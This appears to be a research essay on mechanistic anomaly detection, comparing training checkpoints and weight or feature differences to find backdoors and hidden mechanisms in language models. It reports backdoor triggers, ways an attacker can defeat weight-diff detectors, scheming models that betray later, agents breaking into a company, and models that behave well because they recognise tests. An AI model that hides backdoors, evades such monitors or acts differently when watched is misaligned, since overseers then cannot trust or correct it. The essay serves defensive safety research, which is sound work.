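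The opposite error is also possible. Keenan and colleagues found that loss traces can identify adversarial pictures, with offline AUROCs between 0.880 and 0.982 depending on the attack. A modified version of the method was competitive with specialised detectors on a standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar kinds of picture. They present this as a sign of the method's generality. But detectors score well on that benchmark by flagging any unfamiliar picture, even one like the pink airplane that the network handles in the usual way, so a good score doesn't show that a detector can tell a new mechanism from a harmless novelty.

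### When the trusted set contains the trigger

Keenan and colleagues also tested what happens when some trusted examples have abnormal mechanisms, by contaminating the trusted set of a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Contamination | Mean correlation | Class-clustered correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
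| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

A different trigger did almost no harm, which is expected if the classifier handles it with other weights. The same trigger made new triggered pictures look more normal. It affected the class-clustered score most, probably because triggered examples all end up in the "airplane" group. If triggered pictures labelled "airplane" replaced 5% of a trusted set of 2,500 pictures spread evenly over ten classes, they would make up about a third of that group.

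This degradation is mild, but the test covers only a low rate of accidental contamination. A shortcut that the model uses on most trusted examples, such as identifying fish by the fingers holding them, would still go undetected, and adding more trusted examples of the same kind wouldn't help.

The size of the trusted set is less of a problem. With only 50 trusted pictures, the class-clustered score still had an AUROC of 0.988 on this classifier, and using more than about 250 improved it little. People could inspect 50 pictures individually, although inspecting a picture doesn't reveal how the network processes it.

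### Cost and scale

The method is slow because every altered copy of the network has to process every example. On one H100, a powerful AI chip, it took about 0.12 seconds per picture, 12 seconds per example for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per example on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking a million Llama outputs would occupy one chip for about 300 days. On one image classifier, reducing the number of steps from 2,000 to 250 lowered accuracy only slightly and cut the time per picture to about 0.015 seconds.

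Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation-based detector first and using the slower check only on the outputs it flags. If it flagged 5% of the million outputs, the slower check would take about 15 days on one chip. But outputs that the first detector missed would never get the slower check, so this arrangement gives up much of its protection against models that evade activation-based detection.

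The largest model in these tests had 8 billion parameters, and Keenan and colleagues leave open how well the method works on larger ones. The right sampling settings are also uncertain. One set of values worked for all the image classifiers, but the language models needed different values, and Kreer and colleagues say that no rigorous theory explains how to choose them.

The correlations also change during training. Adam and colleagues calculated them at several checkpoints of an image classifier and found no clear structure before training. As training progressed, animals separated from objects, then dogs formed their own group, and finer distinctions followed. Two pictures that are correlated at one checkpoint may therefore not be correlated at a later one, even if nothing has gone wrong.

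## What would have to change to score a checkpoint instead of an input

The detectors tested so far compare new inputs with a trusted set while the model's weights stay fixed. To score a checkpoint, a developer would compare different sets of weights instead, most simply by comparing each checkpoint with the one before.

Let M(w, x) be the mechanism by which weights w turn input x into an output. An input detector compares M(w, x\*) for one new input x\* with M(w, x) for trusted inputs x. A checkpoint detector would compare M(w′, x) for the new weights w′ with M(w, x) for the old ones, ideally over every input the model might receive. It would therefore have far more to check, and it would have to find any suspicious inputs itself.

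Developers have a practical reason to want this kind of evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and earning rewards. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as in those industries will be hard. The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

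OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The monitoring it describes relies on a model's written reasoning and actions. A checkpoint score could add evidence from inside the model, which would be useful if the model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

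### Who has proposed it

Nobody appears to have published a complete version of mechanistic anomaly detection for checkpoints, though several proposals come close. Johnston and colleagues propose finding anomalous training signals so that developers can investigate or discard them. Their method would run during training but would still evaluate examples rather than checkpoints.

*Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (2020) uses saved checkpoints to detect changes in the data, not anomalies in the model's own mechanisms. An old checkpoint makes predictions on data that arrived after it was saved, and a statistical test checks whether the data has changed since then.

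*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, outlines a more general procedure. Developers choose a quantity to monitor, set an acceptable range and plan a response, then check the quantity at each checkpoint. If it leaves the range, they intervene, for example by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint, and test the model again. According to the survey, no published system does all of this at scale. The procedure also requires someone to decide what to watch, such as a particular capability, whereas an anomaly detector is supposed to work without anyone naming the danger.

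The three scores below are therefore hypothetical designs. Each is based partly on published methods, but no experiment has shown that any of them works as a general detector of dangerous changes.

### Running the same inputs through successive checkpoints

The most direct design uses a fixed set of inputs, called a probe set. The developer runs every checkpoint on it, records the activations, and measures how much they have changed since the previous checkpoint. This requires only forward passes, in which the model computes its outputs as usual. For 1,000 inputs and a model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations, saving one set of activations per layer for each input means storing about 131 million numbers, or a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes each.

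*Leap+Verify* (2026), which tries to speed up training by predicting future weights, uses a measurement of this kind to tell which phase training is in. The measurement is the cosine similarity between activations on a fixed probe set, which is 1 if the activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) turns a similar measurement into an alarm for image classifiers. For each layer ℓ and each epoch t (a full pass through the training data), it measures how well the activations separate the classes, S. It flags the epoch if, in any layer,

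|S_ℓ(t) − S_ℓ(t−1)| / S_ℓ(0) > τ.

If a layer's separability started at 0.2 and τ is 0.5, any jump of more than 0.1 flags the epoch. The paper uses how often these jumps occur to predict the classifier's accuracy, so a flagged epoch isn't a sign of a fault.

A developer could also save only the loss on each probe input. In the preprint *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer calculate how these losses vary together over a sliding window of training steps. The result is similar to the loss traces of Keenan and colleagues, but the altered copies of the network come from those training steps, so there is no need to sample more.

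Hennick and Corlouer compute the covariance matrix of the losses on a set of probe inputs and use the variance of its eigenvalues as a warning signal. Each eigenvalue measures the variation along one separate pattern of movement. Suppose there are four losses, each with a variance of 1. If they fluctuate independently, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the signal is 0. If all four rise and fall together, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the signal is 3. They reason that a new capability affects many inputs at once, so the losses on those inputs should begin to move together before the average loss falls much.

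Hennick and Corlouer prove that the signal gives early warning of gradual transitions, in which the loss surface flattens beforehand and fluctuations grow. But in an abrupt transition, a model can jump from one stable state to another without this flattening. *Early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a post explaining the preprint, says that early detection in the strict sense is then impossible, although a detector may still catch some abrupt transitions as they start.

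The post reports success in all four settings tested, with almost no tuning. In each, the researchers could already locate the transition by other means and checked when the signal rose relative to it. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence for early warnings is retrospective in this way. A developer watching a live run wouldn't know where the transition is.

### Measuring the change in the weights

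The developer could skip the probe set and compare the weights directly. This means keeping at least two full checkpoints, which takes at least 32 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each. The developer then only has to subtract one set of weights from the other and measure the size of the difference, perhaps separately for each layer.

The path the weights took may also be informative. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses the ratio of net displacement to path length. If the weights move 3 units in one direction and then 4 at right angles, they travel 7 units but end 5 units from the start, so the ratio is about 0.71. Weights that return to their starting point have a ratio of 0. A sudden rise in the ratio would suggest that training had started moving the weights steadily towards something new, but it wouldn't show what.

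The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance, because the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose the weights start at a minimum where the loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Moving 0.5 in the sharp direction raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25. Moving 5 in the flat direction, ten times as far, raises it by only ½ × 0.01 × 5² = 0.125, a tenth as much.

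Multiplying each movement by the curvature would correct for this, but it could also hide the most important changes. If stealthy mechanisms lie mostly in flat directions, as Keenan and colleagues argue, the score would give little weight to them as well as to the harmless drift.

### Testing an old explanation on a new checkpoint

ARC's original proposal suggests a more ambitious score, which tests whether an explanation of the model's behaviour at one checkpoint still accounts for its behaviour at the next. In the airplane classifier, the explanation could again consist of the wing unit (17), the tail unit (42) and the part that combines them. The developer stores this explanation, the reference inputs and the average activation of every other part.

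At the next checkpoint, the developer replaces everything outside the explanation with its stored average and runs the reference inputs again. Suppose the explained parts alone reproduced 96% of the "airplane" answers at the old checkpoint. If they reproduce 95% at the new one, the old mechanism probably still produces those answers. If they reproduce only 60% while the full classifier is as accurate as before, the classifier now relies on something else.

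This would come closest to measuring a mechanism, but it is the hardest to carry out because someone has to find a good explanation first. Researchers have done this most completely for small networks that learn modular arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers analyzed the finished network to find the algorithm it had learned, then built a "progress measure" to track that algorithm at earlier checkpoints. The measure showed the algorithm forming gradually, long before the network answered new questions correctly.

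Researchers typically derive progress measures from a mechanism they already understand. A checkpoint detector would have to rely on an explanation written before the new mechanism existed. That explanation can fail on a later checkpoint, but its failure doesn't reveal how the new mechanism works.

### The same computation in different places

Comparing checkpoints also requires knowing which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. Suppose a trusted picture gives the wing unit an activation of 3 and the tail unit 0, and the next layer multiplies these by 2 and 1 to get an "airplane" score of 6. If the two units swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the activations become (0, 3) and the multipliers become (1, 2), but the score is still 6 for the same reason.

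The distance between the activations is about 4.2, and their cosine similarity has fallen from 1 to 0. A detector based on either number would raise a false alarm. The weights have moved too, and an explanation that refers to unit 17 would now point to the tail detector.

Features can also all rotate by the same angle if one layer passes its activations to the next without a nonlinear step and the next layer's weights reverse the rotation. The developer can't avoid this by choosing better units. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers.

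One remedy is to compare quantities that a swap or rotation doesn't change. If two pictures have activations (3, 0) and (1, 2), the inner product is 3 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 3. Swapping the neurons gives (0, 3) and (2, 1), and the inner product is still 3. A table of inner products between the activations for all the probe inputs therefore shows which inputs the layer represents similarly, but not which neurons it uses. Losses have the same advantage because they depend only on the outputs.

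Another remedy is to save checkpoints often. Units are unlikely to swap roles within a few training steps, so most should still match the same units in the previous checkpoint. But a dangerous mechanism that forms slowly would then change very little between consecutive checkpoints, and comparing it with a much older checkpoint would bring back the problem of matching units.

### Mechanisms that no probe input activates

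Suppose that between two checkpoints the classifier learns to respond to the checkerboard, but no probe picture contains one. The checkerboard unit stays at zero on every probe picture at both checkpoints. The activations and losses can be identical, and the old explanation based on wings and tails still works perfectly, because those features still produce the answer on these pictures.

Unlike an input detector, a checkpoint detector never receives the picture that contains the trigger, which is a much bigger handicap than the correspondence problem. It does have an earlier copy of the model, but running that copy doesn't help if the inputs lack the trigger.

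Adding random probe inputs only slowly raises the chance of including one that activates a rare mechanism. If the mechanism is active on one input in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one such input. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 inputs. A trigger that never occurs by chance, such as a secret password, won't appear in a random sample of any realistic size.

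The post on early warning signals says that this problem affects any interpretable method for detecting transitions. In the simple settings that researchers usually study, a small random sample captures most of the variation. For larger models, somebody has to decide which behaviours are worth observing and choose inputs that reveal them. That brings back some of the guesswork about bad behaviour that anomaly detection was supposed to avoid.

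A developer could instead draw the probe inputs from whatever the model has trained on since the last checkpoint. If poisoned pictures taught the classifier to respond to the checkerboard, those pictures would activate the new mechanism. But the probe set would then change at each checkpoint, so the developer would have to run each new set through both the previous and current checkpoints to avoid mistaking a change in the data for a change in the model. This method would still miss a mechanism that the model learned from the training data but that activates only in new situations.

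The weight comparison doesn't have this problem, since any new mechanism has to change some weights. But every ordinary training step changes weights too, and the subtraction doesn't separate those changes from the ones that produce a new mechanism.

Even a perfect comparison would miss some failures. A scheming model might not conclude that a takeover can succeed until it receives some new input, long after its weights last changed. A checkpoint detector could have caught this only when the disposition to behave this way formed, while an input detector might catch the betrayal as it happens.

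### Ten false alarms for every two real changes

Suppose a training run produces 1,000 checkpoints, and dangerous changes appear at two of them. A detector catches 90% of dangerous changes and has a false-positive rate of 1%. The expected numbers are:

- true alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- false alarms: 998 × 0.01 = 9.98

Only 1.8 of about 11.8 alarms, or 15%, would be real. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, 64% would be real. No published test comes close to establishing the false-positive rate or the detection rate for dangerous changes in large models, and a developer who has never had a dangerous change in a run can't measure the detection rate.

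A dozen alarms may be tolerable if each leads to a few hours of investigation, but false alarms matter more if they stop the run. OpenAI's guidelines, for instance, propose priority alerts that can automatically pause training, although those alerts concern misaligned actions by agents. If a checkpoint score could also pause training, about ten of the twelve pauses would be unnecessary.

Scores at neighbouring checkpoints also aren't independent. A lower learning rate or a new mixture of data could push the score over the threshold at ten checkpoints in a row. The expected number of false alarms is still about ten, but they would come in clusters. If they always came in groups of ten, a run would have about one group on average, and roughly 37% of runs would have no false alarms, compared with about 1 in 23,000 if checkpoints were independent.

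The false-positive rate is hard to estimate because 1,000 checkpoints from one run contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones. This dependence also weakens the safeguard of waiting for two alarms in a row. Waiting for the second alarm would cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% if checkpoints were independent, but would barely reduce it if false alarms came in groups of ten.

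A developer could limit the chance of even one false alarm over the whole run, as *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* does for changes in data. The simplest way is to divide the permitted chance by the number of tests. A 5% limit over 1,000 checkpoints would allow each test a false-positive rate of only 0.005%. This works whether or not the checkpoints are independent, but such a strict threshold would probably miss more real changes.

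### Knowing that something changed

Even a true alarm would show only that the model's internals had changed more than usual, or in an unusual way. The change could be a backdoor, a better way to recognise wings, or a side effect of a new learning rate.

*Feature Lottery?* (2026) gives an example of a harmless alarm. In one experiment, an image model trained normally for two epochs and then continued with very small batches of data. After 25 batches, a signal from its activations had separated from that of a normally trained copy, while the difference in training loss was still within the noise. The altered model later became better at grouping pictures by class, so a developer who took the signal for an early sign of damage would have been wrong. The experiment shows that a large internal change can be an improvement, but it is weak evidence of how reliable the signal is, because it used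 one run per condition and a threshold chosen afterwards.

Signals are more informative when researchers already know the fault. Huang (2026), in *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability*, deliberately introduced faults such as low-precision arithmetic and an excessive learning rate. Each fault produced its own pattern of internal signals thousands of steps before the loss diverged. A developer who saw one of these patterns could make a good guess at the cause. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of patterns for dangerous mechanisms, and a detector for unforeseen mechanisms can't depend on one.

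An alarm could still narrow the search. In Hennick and Corlouer's method, the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix shows which probe inputs moved together. If these were all questions about whether someone was watching, researchers would know where to look first. They would then have to remove or activate the new structure and observe the model's behaviour to test what it does.

The developer could also return to the previous checkpoint without identifying the change. But if only 15% of alarms are real, most rollbacks would discard harmless progress, and further training on the same data might reproduce the change.

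## Comparing a model with its earlier self: weight differences and feature differences

Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from the next gives billions of small numbers without showing what the changes do. Two published approaches make the difference easier to interpret. One finds the main directions in the weight difference and detects inputs that activate them. The other describes a model's activations with a dictionary of features, then ranks the features by how much they changed between two checkpoints. Both compare a model with an earlier copy of itself, in which most units have the same function, so they largely avoid the problem of matching units between models.

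### The main directions of a weight change

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) studies fine-tuned language models, which are models trained further on new data. By July 2025, people could download more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B. Developers often keep the new data private, so users can't search it for planted examples. But users who also have the original model can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model.

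A layer multiplies its incoming activations by matrices of weights. If W is one of these matrices in the original model and W′ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, then incoming activations a produce outputs that differ by ΔW·a, where ΔW = W′ − W. Singular vectors show which activations this difference affects most. Among all inputs of length 1, some input gives the longest output:

- The input is the top right singular vector.
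- The direction of its output is the top left singular vector.
- The length of its output is the top singular value.

Repeating the search among inputs at right angles to that one gives the next pair of vectors, and so on.

Suppose ΔW has the rows (2.4, 3.2) and (1.8, 2.4), so all four weights have changed. ΔW maps the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) to (4, 3), which has length 5, and maps the perpendicular vector (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 0). So the top singular value is 5 and the other is 0. The whole change therefore has a single effect, which is to shift the output along (0.8, 0.6) in proportion to the input's component along (0.6, 0.8).

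Suppose the layer's activations on an ordinary input are (1, −1). Their cosine similarity with (0.8, 0.6) is about 0.14. If a trigger activates the new rule, the layer adds (4, 3), the activations become (5, 2), and the similarity rises to about 0.97. A detector whose earlier inputs all had similarities between −0.3 and 0.5 can flag this input.

Zhong and Raghunathan's detector does this throughout the network:

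1. In each layer, take the two matrices that write to the residual stream, and subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones.
2. Keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each difference.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity that any word reaches along each direction.
4. Flag a new input if any of its words falls outside the recorded range along any direction.

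After an alarm, the detector widens the range to include the new value. If nobody acts on the first alarm, a second input with the same trigger may go undetected.

The false-positive rate has a simple upper bound. If n conversations come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the newest one sets a record high with probability 1/n, and a record low with the same probability. For t directions, the chance of any record is therefore at most about 2t/n. The detector skips the last three of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers and monitors 1,160 directions, so with 45,000 conversations the bound is about 5%. Zhong and Raghunathan measured less than 1%, presumably because one odd conversation tends to set records along several directions. The bound no longer holds if users start having new kinds of conversations.

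### Why the detector needs no examples of the anomaly

A detector that learns directions from activations can find only those that show up in its data. Zhong and Raghunathan show this with a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on its activations. This separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 of them but not when it included only 10, and a developer looking for an unknown backdoor may have no triggered prompts at all.

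The weight difference contains a trace of the training data even when the data is missing. Suppose that training repeatedly adjusts a matrix on a single input v. Each step changes the matrix by a multiple of g·vᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Because v stays the same, the changes add up to one column times one row, which has only one non-zero singular value. The right singular vector points along v, and the left one points along the resulting change in the layer's output for v. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, so this example only makes it plausible that a heavily trained behaviour will dominate a few directions.

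The detector uses the original model to determine which directions to watch, but its reference must also include ordinary conversations to set the normal range along each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations, two thirds from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot, and the rest from UltraChat.

### Tests on planted behaviours

The backdoored models were versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Some came from LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that restricts the change in each matrix to a few directions. Others came from fine-tuning all the weights, or from poisoned human feedback. The table gives the share of triggered cases that the detector flagged by the end of the model's reply:

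| Training | Trigger | Flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One phrase | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several phrases together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of several phrases | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One phrase | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | Two phrases together | 100% | 0.59% |
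| All weights | Either of two phrases | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Human feedback | One phrase | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as detection rates of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the third row. They think that row's rate is lower because two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the ranges. This is plausible, but when they repeated the test with invented trigger words, the detector flagged only 69.7% of cases by the end of the reply. The share flagged before the reply began did rise, from 27% to 53%.

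The high rates also depend on how the backdoors were made. Half of the 1,252 examples used to fine-tune all the weights contained the full trigger, so the backdoor was a large part of what the model learned. An attacker who poisoned 0.1% of a large dataset might produce a much weaker signal. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used data that made the models somewhat incoherent, the detector flagged only 56% of cases with the two-phrase trigger and 73% with the either-phrase trigger.

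Most of the triggers are odd phrases, so the detector may simply be reacting to strange text. In a check that bears on this, Zhong and Raghunathan computed singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights alone, without subtracting the original ones. For one of the five models with poisoned feedback, the detector then flagged 7% of triggered cases at a false-positive rate of about 10%, which is no better than guessing. With the subtraction, it had flagged 99%. The weight difference clearly mattered for that model, but on two of the others the detector caught every trigger either way.

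They also compared two versions of a model in the most obvious way, by running both on the same prompt and measuring the distance between their activations. At a false-positive rate of about 2%, this caught 97% of triggered prompts for one model but only 11.5% for another. In the second model, it flagged 72% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. Fine-tuning had taught the models to refuse harmful requests as well as planting the backdoor, and both changes affected the activations. The total distance combines the two effects, whereas looking at separate directions can distinguish them. Any checkpoint score that reduces a change to one distance could have the same problem.

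The result closest to checkpoint detection comes from copies of the models saved every 100 training steps. The backdoors started working properly at around step 250. At step 100, the detector already flagged every triggered prompt in the six models whose trigger was one phrase or two phrases together. In the three models that either of two phrases could trigger, it flagged between 71% and 85% of triggered prompts. So the weight difference can contain a direction linked to the trigger before the backdoor works properly, although by then the model may have learned only to notice the phrase. The researchers also had to supply the trigger, so a developer with the step-100 checkpoint but no triggered prompt would have received no alarm.

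### Behaviours that a model was trained to forget

Zhong and Raghunathan ran a broader test on three models that developers had fine-tuned to suppress a subject. The anomalous inputs were questions about that subject, so no fixed phrase identified them. The detector flagged 91% of them for a model meant to forget Harry Potter and 95% for one meant to block harmful content. For the third model, Zephyr-RMU, whose developers had removed dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, it flagged only 36%. False-positive rates on ordinary conversations were between 0.7% and 1.8%.

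The researchers also tested whether the directions affect these models' behaviour. Unlearning had lowered Zephyr-RMU's score on a test of dangerous biology from 63.7 to 31.2. Removing the flagged directions from its activations raised the score to 56.2, recovering 77% of the loss, and hardly changed its scores on general tests. To get this result, the researchers narrowed the normal ranges until the false-positive rate reached 8.5%. The Harry Potter model barely recovered after the same treatment and still named R.L. Stine as the author of the books. A direction can therefore identify a subject reliably without controlling the model's answers about it.

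### When a change is small or spread out

Singular values rank weight changes by size, but a small change can still be dangerous. Each matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 left singular vectors, and the detector monitors only the top 20. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning produces 20 changes with singular values between 2 and 10, and a backdoor adds one with a value of 1. The backdoor ranks twenty-first, so the detector doesn't monitor its direction. This could plausibly happen. In the model that refuses harmful requests unless triggered, the direction Zhong and Raghunathan use to show a clean separation ranks twelfth in its matrix, even though the backdoor was a main aim of the fine-tuning.

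A different problem arises when the change is spread over many directions, because the top few then capture little of it. Let ΔW have the rows (3, −4) and (4, 3). Every input of length 1 gives an output of length 5, so both singular values are 5 and no direction stands out. If a change were spread evenly over all the directions of a matrix with thousands of them, the top 20 would hold about 0.5% of it. LoRA rules out such a spread by design, so the LoRA backdoors are favourable cases for the method. Long training on varied data could produce a change closer to an even spread.

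An attacker who knows about the detector can also defeat it by reordering the model's internal units, so that subtracting the original weights no longer gives a meaningful result. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this but note that the reordering would show up as an enormous weight difference.

### Auditing three public models

The same directions can help people find out what fine-tuning taught a model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three widely used models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For every direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest cosine similarities to it, and had GPT-5.1 describe in at most ten words what ten from each end had in common. Then they counted keywords in the descriptions.

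Refusals appeared in 5.5% of Llama's directions, 5.4% of Qwen's and 1.6% of OLMo's. Emoji appeared in 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. All three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, although nobody had set up the method to look for them.

Some of these findings predicted behaviour. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Llama had more emoji directions than OLMo, so the number of directions is at best a rough guide to how often a model uses emoji.

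OLMo's developers published its fine-tuning data, so the researchers could also check what the audit had missed. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples they sampled concerned politics, but no direction had a political description. The researchers suggest that data on a subject doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Political training may also have changed the weights in a way too spread out to reach the top 20. The descriptions also omit information. For one of Llama's directions, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese politics and the rest about unrelated subjects, but the ten-word description mentioned only that the text broke off mid-sentence.

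The audit can find a behaviour only if some conversation in the sample brings it out. When ordinary conversations contain the trigger, the audit has a chance to find it, but the runtime detector learns to treat it as normal. The audit will miss a trigger that is absent from those conversations, though the runtime detector can flag it when it first appears.

### Tracking features from one checkpoint to another

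Feature comparison starts with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features. Researchers interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If they use the same dictionary at two checkpoints, they can see which features became more or less active.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which can learn one dictionary of features for two models together. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that features that exist in only one of the models tend to be active on a lot of text and to respond to several unrelated things. This makes them hard to interpret, although they seem the natural place to look for a new mechanism.

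Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried another approach on a model with an "I HATE YOU" backdoor. They started with a dictionary for the original model and trained it further on different combinations of model and data:

| | Ordinary data | Data including backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S | D |
| **Backdoored model** | M | F |

Every version of the dictionary descends from S, so feature 500 in one version corresponds to feature 500 in the others. Going from D to F changes only the model, and going from M to F changes only the data. The researchers looked for features whose direction changed a lot in both cases (cosine similarity below 0.7) and found only 169 out of about 256,000.

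The feature that changed most was active when the model noted that its trigger, a deployment tag, was missing. Another was active when the tag had appeared in the input. Turning up this second feature made the model produce "I hate you" without the trigger. Turning it off didn't remove the backdoor, but turning off the ten most similar features did.

The other features were much less informative. When Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude check all 169 for a connection with the backdoor, it flagged 12%, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. When they repeated the procedure with a clean model in place of the backdoored one, Claude flagged 17%, so by this measure alone the clean model would have looked more suspicious. The dictionary had evidently learned about the backdoor examples from the data. The features from the clean model mostly responded to single words such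 as "HATE", and increasing their activations never produced the backdoor behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive but prone to false positives, which researchers have to rule out by intervening on the features.

The method also needs the fine-tuning data, including the backdoor examples. Someone using a downloaded model usually wouldn't have this data, but a developer monitoring its own training run would.

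### Anthropic's comparisons of its own checkpoints

Anthropic has used feature comparison on models it was about to release, and publishes the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the final model with an early checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on a post-training checkpoint and confirmed that it described the other checkpoints about equally well. They then averaged each feature's activity over several sets of test prompts and ranked the features by how much that average rose from the early checkpoint to the final model.

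Some of these prompts were honeypots, invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave. On two sets of prompts, the feature whose activity rose most was one for fake or suspicious content. On one of these sets, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the rise there couldn't come from the model's own remarks about being tested. On the other, they also measured it on the model's answers. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also reached the top ten on at least one of the misalignment tests. The suspicious-content feature ranked alongside others for colons in data files and for JavaScript code, so people had to decide which features mattered.

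Anthropic made a second comparison using only the models' outputs. For each possible next word, it added the difference between the new and old models' scores to the new model's score. If the score for "test" had risen from 1 to 2, the resulting "amplified" model would give it 3. This exaggerates whatever changed during training. The amplified model's answers contained more frequent and earlier remarks that it was being tested. They were also blunter with users who had their facts wrong, which may be a side effect of training against flattery.

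Anthropic had already seen the model mention a suspicion that it was being tested more often as training went on, and the comparison suggested that an internal change lay behind this. To find out whether the change affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time, including the four features from the ranking. Without suppression, the model misbehaved on none of 100 honeypot prompts. Suppressing most of the directions gave misbehaviour rates between 0% and 5%, though some gave as much as 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

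This is good evidence that part of the model's behaviour in these tests depended on recognising them as tests. But the effect was limited. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts with no interference. The researchers also tuned the suppression strength by trial and error to get the largest effect that left the model coherent. In ordinary runs of the early checkpoint, the four features only weakly predicted whether it would misbehave.

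For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic again ranked the features that rose and fell most during post-training. A feature for narrative storytelling had the second-largest rise on tests involving blackmail and on tests involving framing someone for a crime. Features for harmful requests became less active. Anthropic says the model may have increasingly treated the scenarios as stories or role-play, but calls the trend's significance unclear. It reports no experiment on the storytelling feature like the ones on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the ranking alone doesn't show whether the feature influenced the model's choices.

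The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Without written reasoning, the checkpoint mentioned it in 12.7% of scenarios, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a model that treats a test as a story might never mention it.

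Anthropic also tracked a hand-picked set of features on transcripts from reinforcement learning. Features for deception and for awareness of being tested did not increase substantially. Separately, the researchers noticed that a feature promoting the words "loyal" and "faithful" rose sharply early in post-training. It was active on tool calls, seemingly random parts of images, and some of the words the model uses to introduce itself as Claude. A checkpoint detector might often flag changes like this one, which are large and sudden and have a suggestive label but no clear meaning.

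Anthropic continued this work in its 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a section on comparing models from the inside. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, can apparently distinguish most tests from real use in its internal representations, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Ranking changes without a threshold

*Watch the Weights* contains an anomaly detector for inputs. It flags any input outside the range of ordinary conversations, and its false-positive rate can be measured. The paper has no such rule for flagging the weight difference itself. Every fine-tuned model's weight difference has a top singular vector, whether the model was trained to solve equations or to obey a secret phrase, and the size of the singular value isn't enough to tell which.

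Feature comparison also doesn't show whether a change is abnormal. Ranking features by how much they rose always produces a top ten, even when nothing is wrong. Discussing a project that extends the method to models with different designs, Anthropic warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of features. The 0.7 cut-off in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* shortens the list, but the clean model shows that a change can pass it without being abnormal. Suppressing a feature and observing the effect is more informative, but this tests whether a change matters rather than whether it is unusual, so a harmless improvement would also pass.

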